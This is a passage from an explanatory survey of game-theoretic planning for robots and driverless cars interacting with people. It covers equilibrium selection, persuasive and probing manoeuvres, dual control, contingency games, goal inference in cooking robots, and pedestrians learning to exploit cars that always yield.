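4. Move everybody's strategy a small step towards the solution, and repeat until the movements stop changing.

The steps must be small because the approximations hold only near the simulated movements. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest moving as little as 1% of the way each time. The resulting strategies also specify how each party should react if someone departs from the expected path.

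On a 2017 laptop, the method solved a junction game with two cars and a pedestrian in under a quarter of a second. It was also tested on a wheeled robot crossing a room with two people. The robot replanned every 0.25 seconds, and each calculation took less than 0.05 seconds. When one person turned sharply and unexpectedly, the robot changed its route to keep its distance. The robot test was a demonstration that did not include collision rates or a comparison with another planner.

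The method is not guaranteed to reach an answer. When it does, the answer is an equilibrium of the simplified game, which may not be an equilibrium of the original. The method also needs every party's cost function. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues assumed that each person wants to avoid collisions, and note that this may make the robot less cautious than it would be with other planners. The robot no longer has to be the leader, but it still depends on people to help avoid collisions.

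### Choosing among equilibria

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also simulated three people swapping places in a hallway too narrow for all of them to pass at once. They ran the method 500 times, each from a random initial guess. Nearly all the runs settled into one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In five runs, people came within half a metre of each other, although the method penalised distances under a metre. The result depended on the initial guess, so two robots running the same software could settle on different patterns.

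*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) tested this mismatch with simulated robots that planned for different equilibria. The robots collided in almost all the scenarios, even though they kept replanning. The paper suggests that the same problem could explain road accidents in which one driver misjudges another's path or speed. This is speculative, since a driver can misjudge speed without disagreeing about who should yield.

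Robots that plan for the same equilibrium can also get stuck. In simulations in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), two identical vehicles using a simultaneous-move planner both yielded, which avoided a collision but did not settle which would go first. A difference in initial speeds was enough to settle the order, as were leader and follower roles that both vehicles agreed on, although even a leader yielded when the collision penalty was large enough. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) makes a plausible but unproven connection between the choice among equilibria and news reports of deadlocked driverless cars.

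An agent can infer which equilibrium the other people are already heading for and join it. Peters and Tomlin (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, had a simulated robot do this by comparing people's movements with several equilibria and choosing the one that fitted. The robot predicted their paths more accurately, and every party did better on its own objectives. This works when people have started to move in a recognisable way, but the robot has little evidence to use if they are waiting for it to show its intentions.

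An equilibrium can also be too risky even when everybody agrees on it. In an example from *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025), a father and daughter want to cross the road as a driverless car approaches. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop. If neither side randomises, there are two equilibria: the car keeps its speed and the family waits, or the car stops and the family crosses. Slowing down while they wait is not an equilibrium, because if they are certain to wait, the car can save time by keeping its speed. But if they might step out, slowing down greatly reduces the harm and loses little time. The paper defines a strategically robust equilibrium, in which each party allows for the others departing somewhat from their expected strategies. With a suitable allowance, the car slows down, as a careful driver would.

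### Simpler models of human reasoning

Dragan argues that equilibria would be a poor model of how people make everyday decisions, even if a robot could compute them all. Lin and Tian describe level-k models as a way to approximate drivers' limited reasoning. These models assume that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 driver ignores the other car's choices, a level-1 driver gives the best response to a level-0 driver, and a level-2 driver gives the best response to a level-1 driver.

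Suppose that level-0 drivers in the junction game simply go. Level-1 drivers then wait, and level-2 drivers go because they expect the other car to wait. Two level-1 drivers will deadlock, and two level-2 drivers will crash. The model gives a clear prediction without the need to choose among equilibria, but the robot has to know the other driver's level, because a mistake of one level reverses the prediction.

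A person may also consider only the immediate result of an action. Dragan describes a robot that hands someone a mug to put on a shelf. People tend to take the mug in whatever way is most comfortable at first, even if they will have to twist an arm or change their grip later. If the robot predicts this, it can hold the mug so that the most comfortable grip is also a good one for reaching the shelf. The robot still uses the nested optimisation, but it models the person as planning only one step ahead. This suits tasks where both want the same result, but a driver who wants the same gap in traffic as the robot has less reason to welcome such help.

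In a noisy model, people sometimes make mistakes, and serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. Sadigh used this assumption to learn the driver's reward, but the original planner predicted only the driver's best response. Adding noise to that prediction would make the car more careful, though the right amount is hard to set. Suppose that in the junction game a driver's chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(−delay/200), with the delay in seconds. If the robot goes, she drives into it about 0.7% of the time, which may be a reasonable allowance for inattention. But if the robot waits, she takes the free junction only 51% of the time, because an eight-second delay barely affects her choice in this model. With much less noise, the model would predict sensible choices about small delays but almost no dangerous mistakes. Inattention probably needs to be modelled separately,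 because a distracted driver isn't weighing the consequences at all.

### Persuading a driver to change role

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) addresses the assumption that the human driver will accept being the follower. In its model, either party may lead or follow, both may try to lead, and the driver can change role during the encounter.

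A follower considers everything the other car might do and chooses the movement whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which usually means yielding. This follower is more cautious than the one in Sadigh's planner, which responds to a known plan. A leader assumes the other car is a follower and chooses the movement that works best against one, which usually means going ahead.

The robot infers the driver's role from her movements. At each step it predicts the position and speed of a leader and of a follower, compares both predictions with hers, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. In an invented example, she is 0.1 metres from where a leader would be and 0.5 metres from where a follower would be, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Her position is about 3.8 times as likely if she is leading as if she is following, so the robot's belief that she is leading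 rises from 50% to 79%.

The model driver makes the same inference about the robot. She tends to follow if she thinks it is probably leading, and to lead if she thinks it is following. A number between zero and one sets the chance that she switches when her role doesn't fit the robot's.

The robot uses this to plan in two stages. It assumes that the driver will keep her current role for the first part of the planning period, then reconsider it based on how the robot has just moved. With two possible roles in each stage, there are four possible futures, and the robot picks the movement that does best on average across them. Maintaining speed, for instance, can help because it makes the robot look like a leader, which makes the driver more likely to give way. The plan must keep the cars' reference points at least 7.5 metres apart with a probability of at least 98%. The robot replans as the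 encounter continues.

He and colleagues tested the planner at a simulated junction. The first car to reach a line near the junction had the right of way. The robot started 20 metres from the conflict point at 4 metres a second, and the simulated driver's starting position and speed varied around the same values. Each percentage below comes from 1,000 runs.

| Driver's actual chance of changing role | Chance assumed by the robot | Robot first, driver starts as leader | Robot first, driver starts as follower |
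|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No persuasive planning | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 82.9% | 96.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| 100% | 98% | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| 100% | 95% | 0.0% | 38.9% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

When the other driver started as a leader, the robot arrived first in 87.8% of runs with persuasive planning and in none without it. This comparison somewhat favors persuasion, because the robot started those runs as a follower when it planned without persuasion. Persuasion made almost no difference when the other driver was already following.

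Even when the robot badly overestimated the driver's willingness to change, it still usually went first. This may be partly because the simulated driver can reconsider repeatedly. If she has a 30% chance of changing each time, she has an 83% chance of changing within five opportunities. He and colleagues did not report any runs with a driver who never changes, which is the most dangerous case for a robot that expects to persuade her.

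The sharp drop between 98% and 95% comes from the safety limit. If the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the driver will keep leading, going first can break the 2% limit on risk, so it yields. It would be hard to justify 98% confidence that a real driver will change role, so with this limit and an honest estimate, the robot would probably yield to most drivers who seemed to be leading.

The cars never collided or came closer than the safety distance in any run. This is encouraging, but they were travelling at about 14 kilometres an hour, which left room to back off, and the simulated driver followed the same kind of model that the robot used to predict her. He and colleagues list tests with people and comparisons with other planners as future work. They also report only which car arrived first, so their results don't show whether persuasion reduced the total delay or just shifted it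 from the robot to the driver.

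## Acting to find out what the other party intends

The robot that He and colleagues simulated moved in ways meant to persuade another driver to yield. A robot can also move to learn what another driver intends. For example, a motorist who wants to change lanes, and can't tell whether the car alongside will make room, may drift a little towards the line and watch whether that car brakes. Acting partly to see how the other party responds is called probing.

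### Probing, watching, signalling and pressing

An agent that only watches the other party may not see the behaviour it needs to learn from. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who followed a self-driving car at 20 metres a second but preferred 25. After 50 seconds, a planner that only watched estimated her preferred speed at 19.86 metres a second, because she had shown no sign of wanting to go faster. A planner that chose its movements to test its current estimate arrived at 23.56.

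An agent can use the same action to signal, which changes what the other party believes, and to probe, which changes what the agent itself believes. For example, a car that creeps into a junction tests how the other driver responds and also shows her that it is trying to go. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models lane changes as communication in both directions at once.

An agent applies pressure to change what the other party does. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the car did this after it had finished probing. If the driver's preferred speed seemed to be above a cut-off, such as 23 metres a second, the car slowed down in front of her so that she would move to the inner lane. One way to tell probing from pressure is to ask whether the agent would make the same move if it already knew what the other party intended. A car that already knew the driver's preferred speed would have no reason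 to probe, but blocking her would still get her to change lanes.

### Dual control

Any action taken under uncertainty has a direct effect, such as lost time or a narrower gap, and can also affect what the agent will know when it next has to choose. Engineers call planning for both effects dual control, a term that goes back to work by A. A. Feldbaum in 1960. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, write the ideal plan as a recursion. If x is the physical situation, b the agent's belief and u its action, the lowest expected cost from here on is

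V(x, b) = min over u of [cost of u now + expected value of V(x′, b′)]

where x′ and b′ are the situation and the belief one step later. The later belief depends on u because the other party's reaction to u is part of the evidence. The best plan will accept a cost now to get better information, but only if the information saves more than that later. Knowledge that changes no decision is worth nothing in this formula.

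The junction game, which measures delays in seconds and adds a 1,000-second penalty for a collision, can show how this works. Suppose 30% of drivers are impatient and go no matter what the agent does. The other 70% are patient, so they wait if the agent waits and yield if it creeps forward or goes. Creeping forward delays the agent by one second, after which it observes the driver's response and decides what to do.

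| Agent's plan | Patient driver (70%) | Impatient driver (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Go at once | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Creep, then go or wait | 1 | 6 | 2.5 |

Waiting also reveals the driver's type, since only impatient drivers go. But if the driver is patient, the agent learns this only after both cars have lost eight seconds, whereas creeping reveals it with a loss of one second.

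The average of 2.5 seconds assumes that the agent never misreads the response. If it takes an impatient driver for a patient one, it goes and loses 1,000 seconds instead of 5. Let m be the share of impatient drivers that it misreads in this way. The average loss is then

2.5 + 0.3 × 995 × m

which exceeds 7.1 once m is above about 1.5%. With a collision penalty of 10,000 seconds, the limit falls to about 0.15%. The opposite mistake is much cheaper, because both cars just wait. The agent could misread four patient drivers in five as impatient and still do slightly better than if it never probed.

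The agent should therefore demand strong evidence that the driver is patient before it goes. In this game, it should go only if the chance that the driver is impatient is below 0.8%. To bring that chance down from 30%, it needs to see a response more than 53 times as likely from a patient driver as from an impatient one. A slight dip in speed probably isn't enough.

An agent shouldn't always probe, even if probing would reveal for certain whether the other driver is impatient. If fewer than about one driver in a thousand is impatient, the agent should go at once, and if more than seven in eight are, it should wait. In both cases, the information is worth less than the second it takes to get it.

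A planner can't compute exact solutions for real traffic. With four possible actions and three possible reactions to each, it would have to consider 12 combinations after one step and about 62 billion after ten.

### Rewarding information directly

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, added a reward for information to their response-based planner. At each step, the robot's reward is

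H(belief now) − H(belief next) + λ × (reward for driving well)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ b(φ) log b(φ), where b(φ) is the probability the robot assigns to type φ. Entropy is zero when the robot is certain of the type and highest when every type is equally likely. The weight λ sets how much good driving counts relative to learning.

The planner predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would each respond to an action, and favours actions where the predictions differ. To model distraction, Sadigh and colleagues reduced the weight on avoiding collisions in the driver's reward they had learned from recordings. In simulation, the car nudged towards the lane of a driver beside it, braked in front of a driver behind it, and inched into a junction. Attentive drivers reacted, while distracted ones mostly carried on.

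In all these cases, the probing car's final estimates were more accurate than those of a car that only watched, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones. Probing also gave significantly better estimates in a study with people, whom the researchers sometimes distracted with mobile phones.

This method's weakness is that it rewards information that reduces entropy even when that information would not change the car's next choice. At the junction, evidence that cuts the probability that the driver is impatient from 30% to 5% removes two-thirds of the entropy, but the car should still wait because 5% is far above the 0.8% threshold. A designer can compensate only by adjusting the weight λ, which Sadigh and colleagues chose by experiment. They claimed that their method gives better estimates of the driver's state, not that it solves the full planning problem better. A decade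 later, *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) still uses an entropy term with an adjustable weight.

### Implicit dual control

Hu and Fisac approximate the recursion itself, so nobody has to choose how much weight to give information. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures that branches over a small sample of driver types and reactions for the first few steps, updating its belief along each branch. After that, each future continues without branching or new evidence. An action that distinguishes the types early lets the car follow a route better suited to each branch, which lowers the average cost. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) calls such methods particularly attractive because they need no separate information term.

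In a simulated example from *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car on a slip road doesn't know whether a driver on the main road is cautious or aggressive. At 0.8 seconds it accelerates, sacrificing some short-term performance, because her response will help it decide whether to merge ahead of her or behind her. She yields, and the car concludes that she is cautious. The acceleration may also have pressured her to yield, so this example doesn't show how much the information alone helped.

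Hu and Fisac compared several planners in simulated overtaking, with 100 trials for each setting. Their planner consistently had lower driving costs than one with an explicit information term. Another planner used Peters and Tomlin's method of joining the equilibrium that others seem to be heading for. In one trial, it stayed behind another car for the full ten seconds and never detected that the driver was willing to make room. Hu and Fisac's planner overtook her in six seconds.

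Hu and Fisac report that their planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least careful setting. That is far too high for a real road, so the results are better evidence of which planner is preferable than of whether any is safe. The simulated drivers also followed the same kind of game model that the planner used to predict them. Each calculation took about half a second with one other driver and four seconds with three other people, both longer than the simulation's 0.2-second time steps.

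### Contingency games

A driver who sees a pedestrian hesitate in the middle of the road may ease off, ready to pass on either side, because she expects to know soon which way he will walk. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, turned this reasoning into a planning method. The robot makes a separate plan for each thing the pedestrian might want, but all the plans must begin with the same actions. They can differ only after a branching time, when the robot expects to know his intention. The robot minimises its average cost over the plans:

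Σ b(θ) × J(robot's plan for θ, pedestrian's path for θ)

where b(θ) is the probability of intention θ and J is the robot's cost. The pedestrian's path for each intention is his best response to the matching robot plan, so the solution is an equilibrium.

The choice of branching time greatly affects what the robot does and how much time it loses. If the plan branches at the very start, the robot acts as if the most likely intention were certain. At the junction, it goes at once, with an average loss of 300 seconds. If the plan branches only at the end, the robot assumes that it will never learn anything, so it waits and loses 7.1 seconds. If it creeps forward with a plan ready for each response, it loses 2.5 seconds.

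To keep the game solvable, Peters and colleagues assume that only the robot is uncertain and that the person's intention is one of a short list. They also treat the robot's belief about that intention as fixed until the branching time and completely certain afterwards. The robot estimates the branching time by simulating how quickly its belief would settle if the person followed each predicted path exactly. Because this time is an input to the plan, the robot prepares for new information but doesn't choose actions to get it sooner.

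Peters and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a jaywalking pedestrian and of overtaking on a motorway, with 70 starting positions for the other road users and five levels of human predictability. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed in fewer than 1% of runs. The contingency planner also performed better on the planning objective than a planner that assumed the uncertainty would never resolve. It did better still when given the true branching time, calculated in hindsight, so better estimates of when the uncertainty will resolve would help.

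### Keeping a distance until intent is clear

An uncertain car has more reason to probe, but also more reason to keep its distance. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, use one measure of uncertainty to control both. They define clarity as

β = 1/(1 + v)

where v is the variance of the car's estimate of a driver's hidden trait, such as aggressiveness. The planner adds a penalty of λ(1 − β), averaged over the steps it looks ahead, so it gains from actions that raise clarity. It also requires a wider safety margin when v is larger, and checks this margin against the average of the worst predicted outcomes.

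Wang and colleagues prove that probing can raise the planned cost of driving by at most λ(1 − β), where β is the current clarity, plus any error in solving the plan. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and this limit falls from 0.5λ to 0.2λ. The car therefore loses its incentive to probe as it learns, without needing a rule for when to stop. But the limit applies only to the cost that the car's model predicts, so if the model is bad, the actual cost of a probe can be much higher.

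In the study's 5,000 simulations, the planner had the best results of those compared. It succeeded in 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of junction crossings, with collisions in 1.2% and 1.4% respectively. But under the junction game's penalties, a 1.2% collision rate would by itself lose the car an average of 12 seconds per encounter, more than the 8 seconds lost when both cars wait. The simulated encounters may have been unusually difficult, but a car with that record on real roads would do better to wait at the junction.

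### Critical decision points

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that tries to bring about critical decision points early. These are situations in which different goals would lead a person to take different next actions. For example, someone may fetch oats to make either oatmeal or a parfait, but fetching salt suggests oatmeal and fetching sugar suggests a parfait.

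The robot starts with a list of possible goals and various ways in which a person might pursue each one. From these it works out how likely each next action is under each goal, given the situation s and the history h. It then adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s, h) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ gives the probabilities of the next actions under goal i, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. Suppose D runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If the next ingredient is oats in all three recipes, M is 0. If it is sugar in two and salt in the third, M is 2, and if it is different in each, M is 3. A situation is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

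The robot searches several turns ahead for actions that help with the task and lead to situations where the person's actions reveal what they intend. In the kitchen, it often does the jobs common to several dishes itself. If it gathers the ingredients that a salad and a stew share, the person has to do something more specific, such as putting kale in a bowl or a pan.

The simulated kitchen had 30 recipes, which took an average of 18.7 steps if no actions were wasted. The person and the robot took turns, and only the person knew the recipe.

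| Planner | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian delegation, which helps with the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

The full planner typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle, earlier than the other planners. The information-gain planner often took specific actions that narrowed its belief but didn't belong to the recipe. In a demonstration with a physical robot, for example, it fetched an onion for a kale and tomato smoothie. Ghose and colleagues had adapted this planner from Sadigh and colleagues' driving method, so the difference in performance may partly reflect how well the adaptation suited cooking.

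A robot in a kitchen could often just ask what the other person intends. Ghose and colleagues left speech out to see how much the robot could learn from actions alone, and they suggest combining speech and actions in future work.

Another test of the idea was a game of hide-and-seek in which a robot had to catch a hider it could see only some of the time. The hider followed a secret route, made a fixed evasive move whenever it saw the robot, and then returned to its route. The robot showed itself to drive the hider towards a place where the possible routes split. It then slipped out of sight and watched which way the hider went, which helped reveal its route.

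The method was faster than both baselines in all four simulated environments. In 30 runs with physical robots, it took an average of 27 time steps to catch the hider. Exploring at random took 39 steps longer, and heading for the hider whenever it was visible took 24 steps longer. However, a researcher steered the hider along routes that were already on the robot's list. The method also assumes that people act rationally, keep the same goal and never wait a turn. Ruling out waiting makes the problem easier, because it prevents deadlock and stops people from concealing their goals by doing nothing.

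### When the goal changes

Someone's goal may change soon after a probe reveals it. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, simulated a robot helping cooks who switched recipes midway. The robot tracks several subsets of the cook's past actions, each consistent with at least one recipe. If no subset fits any recipe once a new action is added, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then sets aside the most specific past actions until the rest fit a recipe again, and looks for an action that would help with several of the recipes still possible.

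Across 870 pairs of recipes, the robot identified the cook's new goal after a switch sooner than the comparison methods did, even when the cook made mistakes 10% of the time. The simulated cooks each switched only once. The method can also be slow to detect a change, because the cook's first actions after switching may still fit the old recipe. In a demonstration with a real robot, the cook switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait, and the robot detected the change when the cook put the yogurt into a glass instead of the blender.

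The robot took two to five seconds to choose each action, which is much too slow for a junction, because a driver can lose patience in that time. Suppose that, after a successful probe, the agent estimates a 0.5% chance that the other driver is impatient, which is low enough to go. If a patient driver has a 1% chance of losing patience each second, the chance rises to about 1.5% a second later, and the agent should wait. The agent has to act quickly on what it has learned or probe again.

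### People who act to be understood

Someone who knows that a robot is trying to infer their goal may choose actions that make it obvious. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives the example of a robot helping a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and another on top, in either order.

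A robot that reads actions literally assumes that a person who wants B is equally likely to start with either block. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot's estimate of the probability that they want A rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). An initial estimate of 25% rises to only 40%, so the robot puts the next block on top and completes B. If b is less than one-third, a person who wants A cannot stop the robot from building B.

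A robot that expects people to teach can draw a stronger conclusion. Someone who wanted B could have put the block on top, which would have ruled out A. Since the person put it on the side instead, they probably want A.

This conclusion is wrong if a person who wants B isn't trying to teach and happens to start at the side. Some alignment researchers have questioned this kind of inference because it is sensitive to assumptions about how people behave. Lazarski and Fisac reply that even if those assumptions are wrong, the robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

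Which robot does better depends on how many people teach. If a quarter of people want A, the literal robot builds the wrong shape 25% of the time. The other robot is always right with people who teach, but it is wrong 37.5% of the time with people who don't, because half of those who want B start at the side. It therefore makes fewer mistakes than the literal robot if more than a third of people teach. Lazarski and Fisac's reply is more convincing for a household robot, whose owner can learn how it interprets actions, than for a car that meets each driver once.

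### People who hide their aims

People can also mislead an agent that probes them. At the junction, a patient driver who yields to the creeping agent loses 5 seconds. If she knows that the agent is testing her, she can roll forward as an impatient driver would, and the agent will let her go first. If every patient driver did this, the agent would learn nothing about the driver's type and would lose 6 seconds per meeting, 1 from creeping and 5 from yielding. That is still less than the 7.1 seconds it loses by waiting, because the bluff settles who goes first.

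Bluffing of this kind doesn't make the agent more likely to mistake an impatient driver for a patient one, which is the most dangerous misreading. An impatient driver who pretended to be patient would encourage the agent to drive into her path. A negotiator who uses offers to find out the other side's limit is more exposed to bluffing, because people often gain by hiding their limits and so may respond misleadingly.

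Research on probing often assumes that people won't try to mislead the agent. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a robot that moves among people to estimate their personalities, and assumed that nobody would act to influence it. The hide-and-seek game comes closer to testing concealment, but its hider had a fixed reaction to being seen and never tried to mislead the seeker.

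### Probes that alarm or endanger

A car that brakes to see whether the driver behind is paying attention is most at risk if that driver isn't. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres a second, 25 metres apart. If the front car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds and then holds its speed, a driver who doesn't react will be 21 metres behind and have about five seconds before a collision. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead, she will be 13 metres behind and have about one second. Braking gently leaves the front car time to speed up again, but it may provoke a weaker reaction that is harder to read.

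Sadigh and colleagues kept collision avoidance in the car's reward while it was probing, but left open how people would feel about being tested. Ji and colleagues described a trade-off between gathering information and keeping people comfortable, and made their robot less aggressive.

In Ji and colleagues' simulations, probing reduced the error in the robot's personality estimates by 29.2% and its uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with passive observation. The robot's confidence therefore grew much more than its accuracy. This could be harmless if the robot was underconfident when it only observed. But if the probing robot is overconfident, using the same approach in traffic could be dangerous, because in the junction example an agent must misread no more than about 1.5% of impatient drivers.

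A probe that frightens someone can also produce misleading evidence. A pedestrian who steps back when a car creeps forward may have intended to cross until the car moved. If the car infers that she didn't want to cross, it will drive on and count the encounter as a success.

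## What happens when people learn that an agent always yields

As an agent learns about the people it meets, they also learn how it behaves. A pedestrian who has seen driverless cars stop for her many times has good reason to expect the next one to stop, and may start stepping out without waiting for a gap.

### Millard-Ball's argument

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that this could change how whole cities work. The argument has three steps:

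1. Where there are no traffic lights, pedestrians usually yield to cars even when they have the right of way. They have far more to lose in a collision, and the driver may be drunk or distracted.
2. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted, and its software obeys the law and avoids risks.
3. Pedestrians will therefore cross whenever they like, provided the car can see them and has room to brake.

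Suppose that crossing now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that being hit would be as bad for her as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. She should cross only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below one in a million, so she waits if she can't be that sure a stranger will stop.

Pedestrians' behavior evidently depends on local custom as well as fear of driver error. In Manhattan, according to UC Santa Cruz, pedestrians often claim their right of way at crossings, and drivers expect this and slow down. Pedestrians do this even though Manhattan drivers, too, can be drunk or distracted. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly while tourists hesitate. These examples support the idea that people learn how traffic behaves, but they also suggest that cities will respond differently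 to the same cars.

The second step holds only if the pedestrian can tell that a car is driverless and has left it enough room to stop. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, whatever its software does. Pedestrians who get used to driverless cars may also step out in front of human drivers. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations in which inconsistencies between the two kinds of car could lead to more crashes while they share the road.

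The best field evidence for the third step comes from driverless minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports that local people learned that the minibuses stopped for any obstacle. Pedestrians and other vehicles then regularly pushed in front, sometimes just for fun. This account draws on a study of 22 hours of video, later published as *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019). The evidence shows that some people exploit a vehicle that always stops, but not what share of people do so or how much time the passengers lost.

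How long a car waits if it always yields depends on how many people want to cross. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and the car needs a five-second gap to get past. If one arrives every ten seconds on average, the car waits about 1.5 seconds. If one arrives every two seconds, it waits about 17 seconds, and if one arrives every second, it waits more than two minutes. Always yielding therefore delays a car only briefly on most streets but can almost stop it on the busiest ones, which are the places Millard-Ball had in mind.

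### Would this be bad for cities?

Millard-Ball sees possible benefits as well as problems in pedestrians' new power. If cars become slow in dense centres, people may walk or cycle instead, and planners could move drop-offs to the edge of commercial districts. According to UC Santa Cruz, parking takes up nearly a third of urban land in some places, and cities could use some of that space for other purposes.

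The effect could also be the opposite. Planners could fence off the pavements, remove crossings and punish jaywalking more often. People who can work or rest in a driverless car may also accept longer commutes, which would encourage sprawl. Millard-Ball points out that driverless cars might also exploit each other's caution, cutting in and relying on the other car to brake.

The number of people who have to wait also matters. If a driverless bus with 30 passengers stops for five seconds so that one pedestrian can save ten, the passengers lose 150 seconds in total. Giving pedestrians priority seems reasonable on a shopping street where nearly everyone is on foot, but it is harder to defend on a main bus route. A city could set different rules for each street, and may not want a car's braking software to decide by default.

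### Sequential Chicken

Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) proposed a game called Sequential Chicken in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* to model how a car and a pedestrian settle who goes first. The game divides each player's path into squares, numbered down to the point where the paths cross. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose whether to move slowly, by one square, or fast, by two. They cannot stop, steer aside or signal. They collide if both are within their last two squares, 1 and 0, at the same time. The collision zone is two squares long so that a fast move cannot skip it.

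Each turn is a small game of Chicken whose outcomes are mostly further games. If the car is y squares away and the pedestrian x squares away, the value of their position is

v(y, x) = value of the game with outcomes

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Car fast** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The software solves the positions nearest the crossing point first and works outwards.

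Suppose that both players are three squares away, a turn lasts one second and a collision is as bad as losing 100 seconds. A slow move covers one square less than a fast one, so it costs half a second. If both move fast, both land on square 1 and collide. If both move slowly, both land on square 2, where every combination of moves leads to a collision because neither can stop. If only one moves fast, that player gets through safely before the other. The losses in seconds are:

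| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | 100.5 each | car 0.5, pedestrian 0 |
| **Car fast** | car 0, pedestrian 0.5 | 100 each |

Let q be the chance that the other player moves fast. A player who moves fast loses 100q seconds on average, and one who moves slowly loses 0.5q + 100.5(1 − q), which is 100.5 − 100q. These are equal when q is 50.25%, so in the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each moves fast about half the time. They collide in half of their encounters, and each loses 50.25 seconds on average.

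That figure then goes into the calculation for players four squares away, and so on. Players who start further apart have more chances to settle who goes first, which happens as soon as one moves slowly while the other moves fast. With the same penalties, the chance of a collision is about 20% from five squares away and 2% from ten. These chances are high partly because neither player can stop, whereas real cars and pedestrians usually can.

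### Does the car need to threaten anyone?

If the car always moved slowly when challenged, a pedestrian who knew this would always move fast, and the car would never go first. Fox and colleagues concluded that when position is the only signal, optimal behaviour for both players must include some chance of a collision.

This conclusion depends on the choice of equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the car always yields and the pedestrian always goes. From three squares away, the car then loses half a second, compared with 50.25 seconds when both randomise. From ten squares away, it loses 1 second by always yielding and 2.6 seconds when both randomise. In this game, the car never loses less on average by randomising than by always yielding, because the risk of a collision outweighs or cancels any time it saves.

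A threat is more useful as a commitment. The pedestrian who would save 10 seconds by crossing should wait if she believes there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the car won't stop. If everyone believed this and waited, the car would never have to carry out the threat. But people could not learn about such a small risk by crossing the road, because a thousand crossings in front of this car would almost certainly look the same as a thousand in front of one that always stopped. People would have to hear about it from the manufacturer, or from news that a car had hit someone.

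### Testing the model with people

In an early test, Camara and colleagues had eight pairs of people play Sequential Chicken as a board game, starting ten squares from the crossing point. In some games, the first player across won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither got any if they collided. These games had more collisions than those without chocolates. In both versions, people seemed to care more about saving time than avoiding a crash, perhaps because they treated the game as a contest.

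Later studies got very different results depending on the setting. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, the model fitted best if a collision counted as equivalent to a delay of about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit people, they behaved as though avoiding a collision was worth almost any delay. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, considered the virtual-reality results much more realistic.

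Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, then tested the model at the University of Lincoln with a real vehicle, a converted mobility scooter. The scooter can travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour (Soni, Waltham and colleagues, 2026, *OpenPodcar2*), but its software limited it to 0.2 metres a second for this experiment. To slow the pedestrians by a similar proportion, the researchers told them to put one foot on every floor tile. A passenger held a safety handle that cut the power when released.

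The car checked every half-second whether it and the pedestrian were on course to reach the crossing point at about the same time. If they were, it used Sequential Chicken to choose between full and half speed. In the experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times. Soni and Fox identified 572 conflict states, moments when the two were on course to collide, among 5,773 recorded data points.

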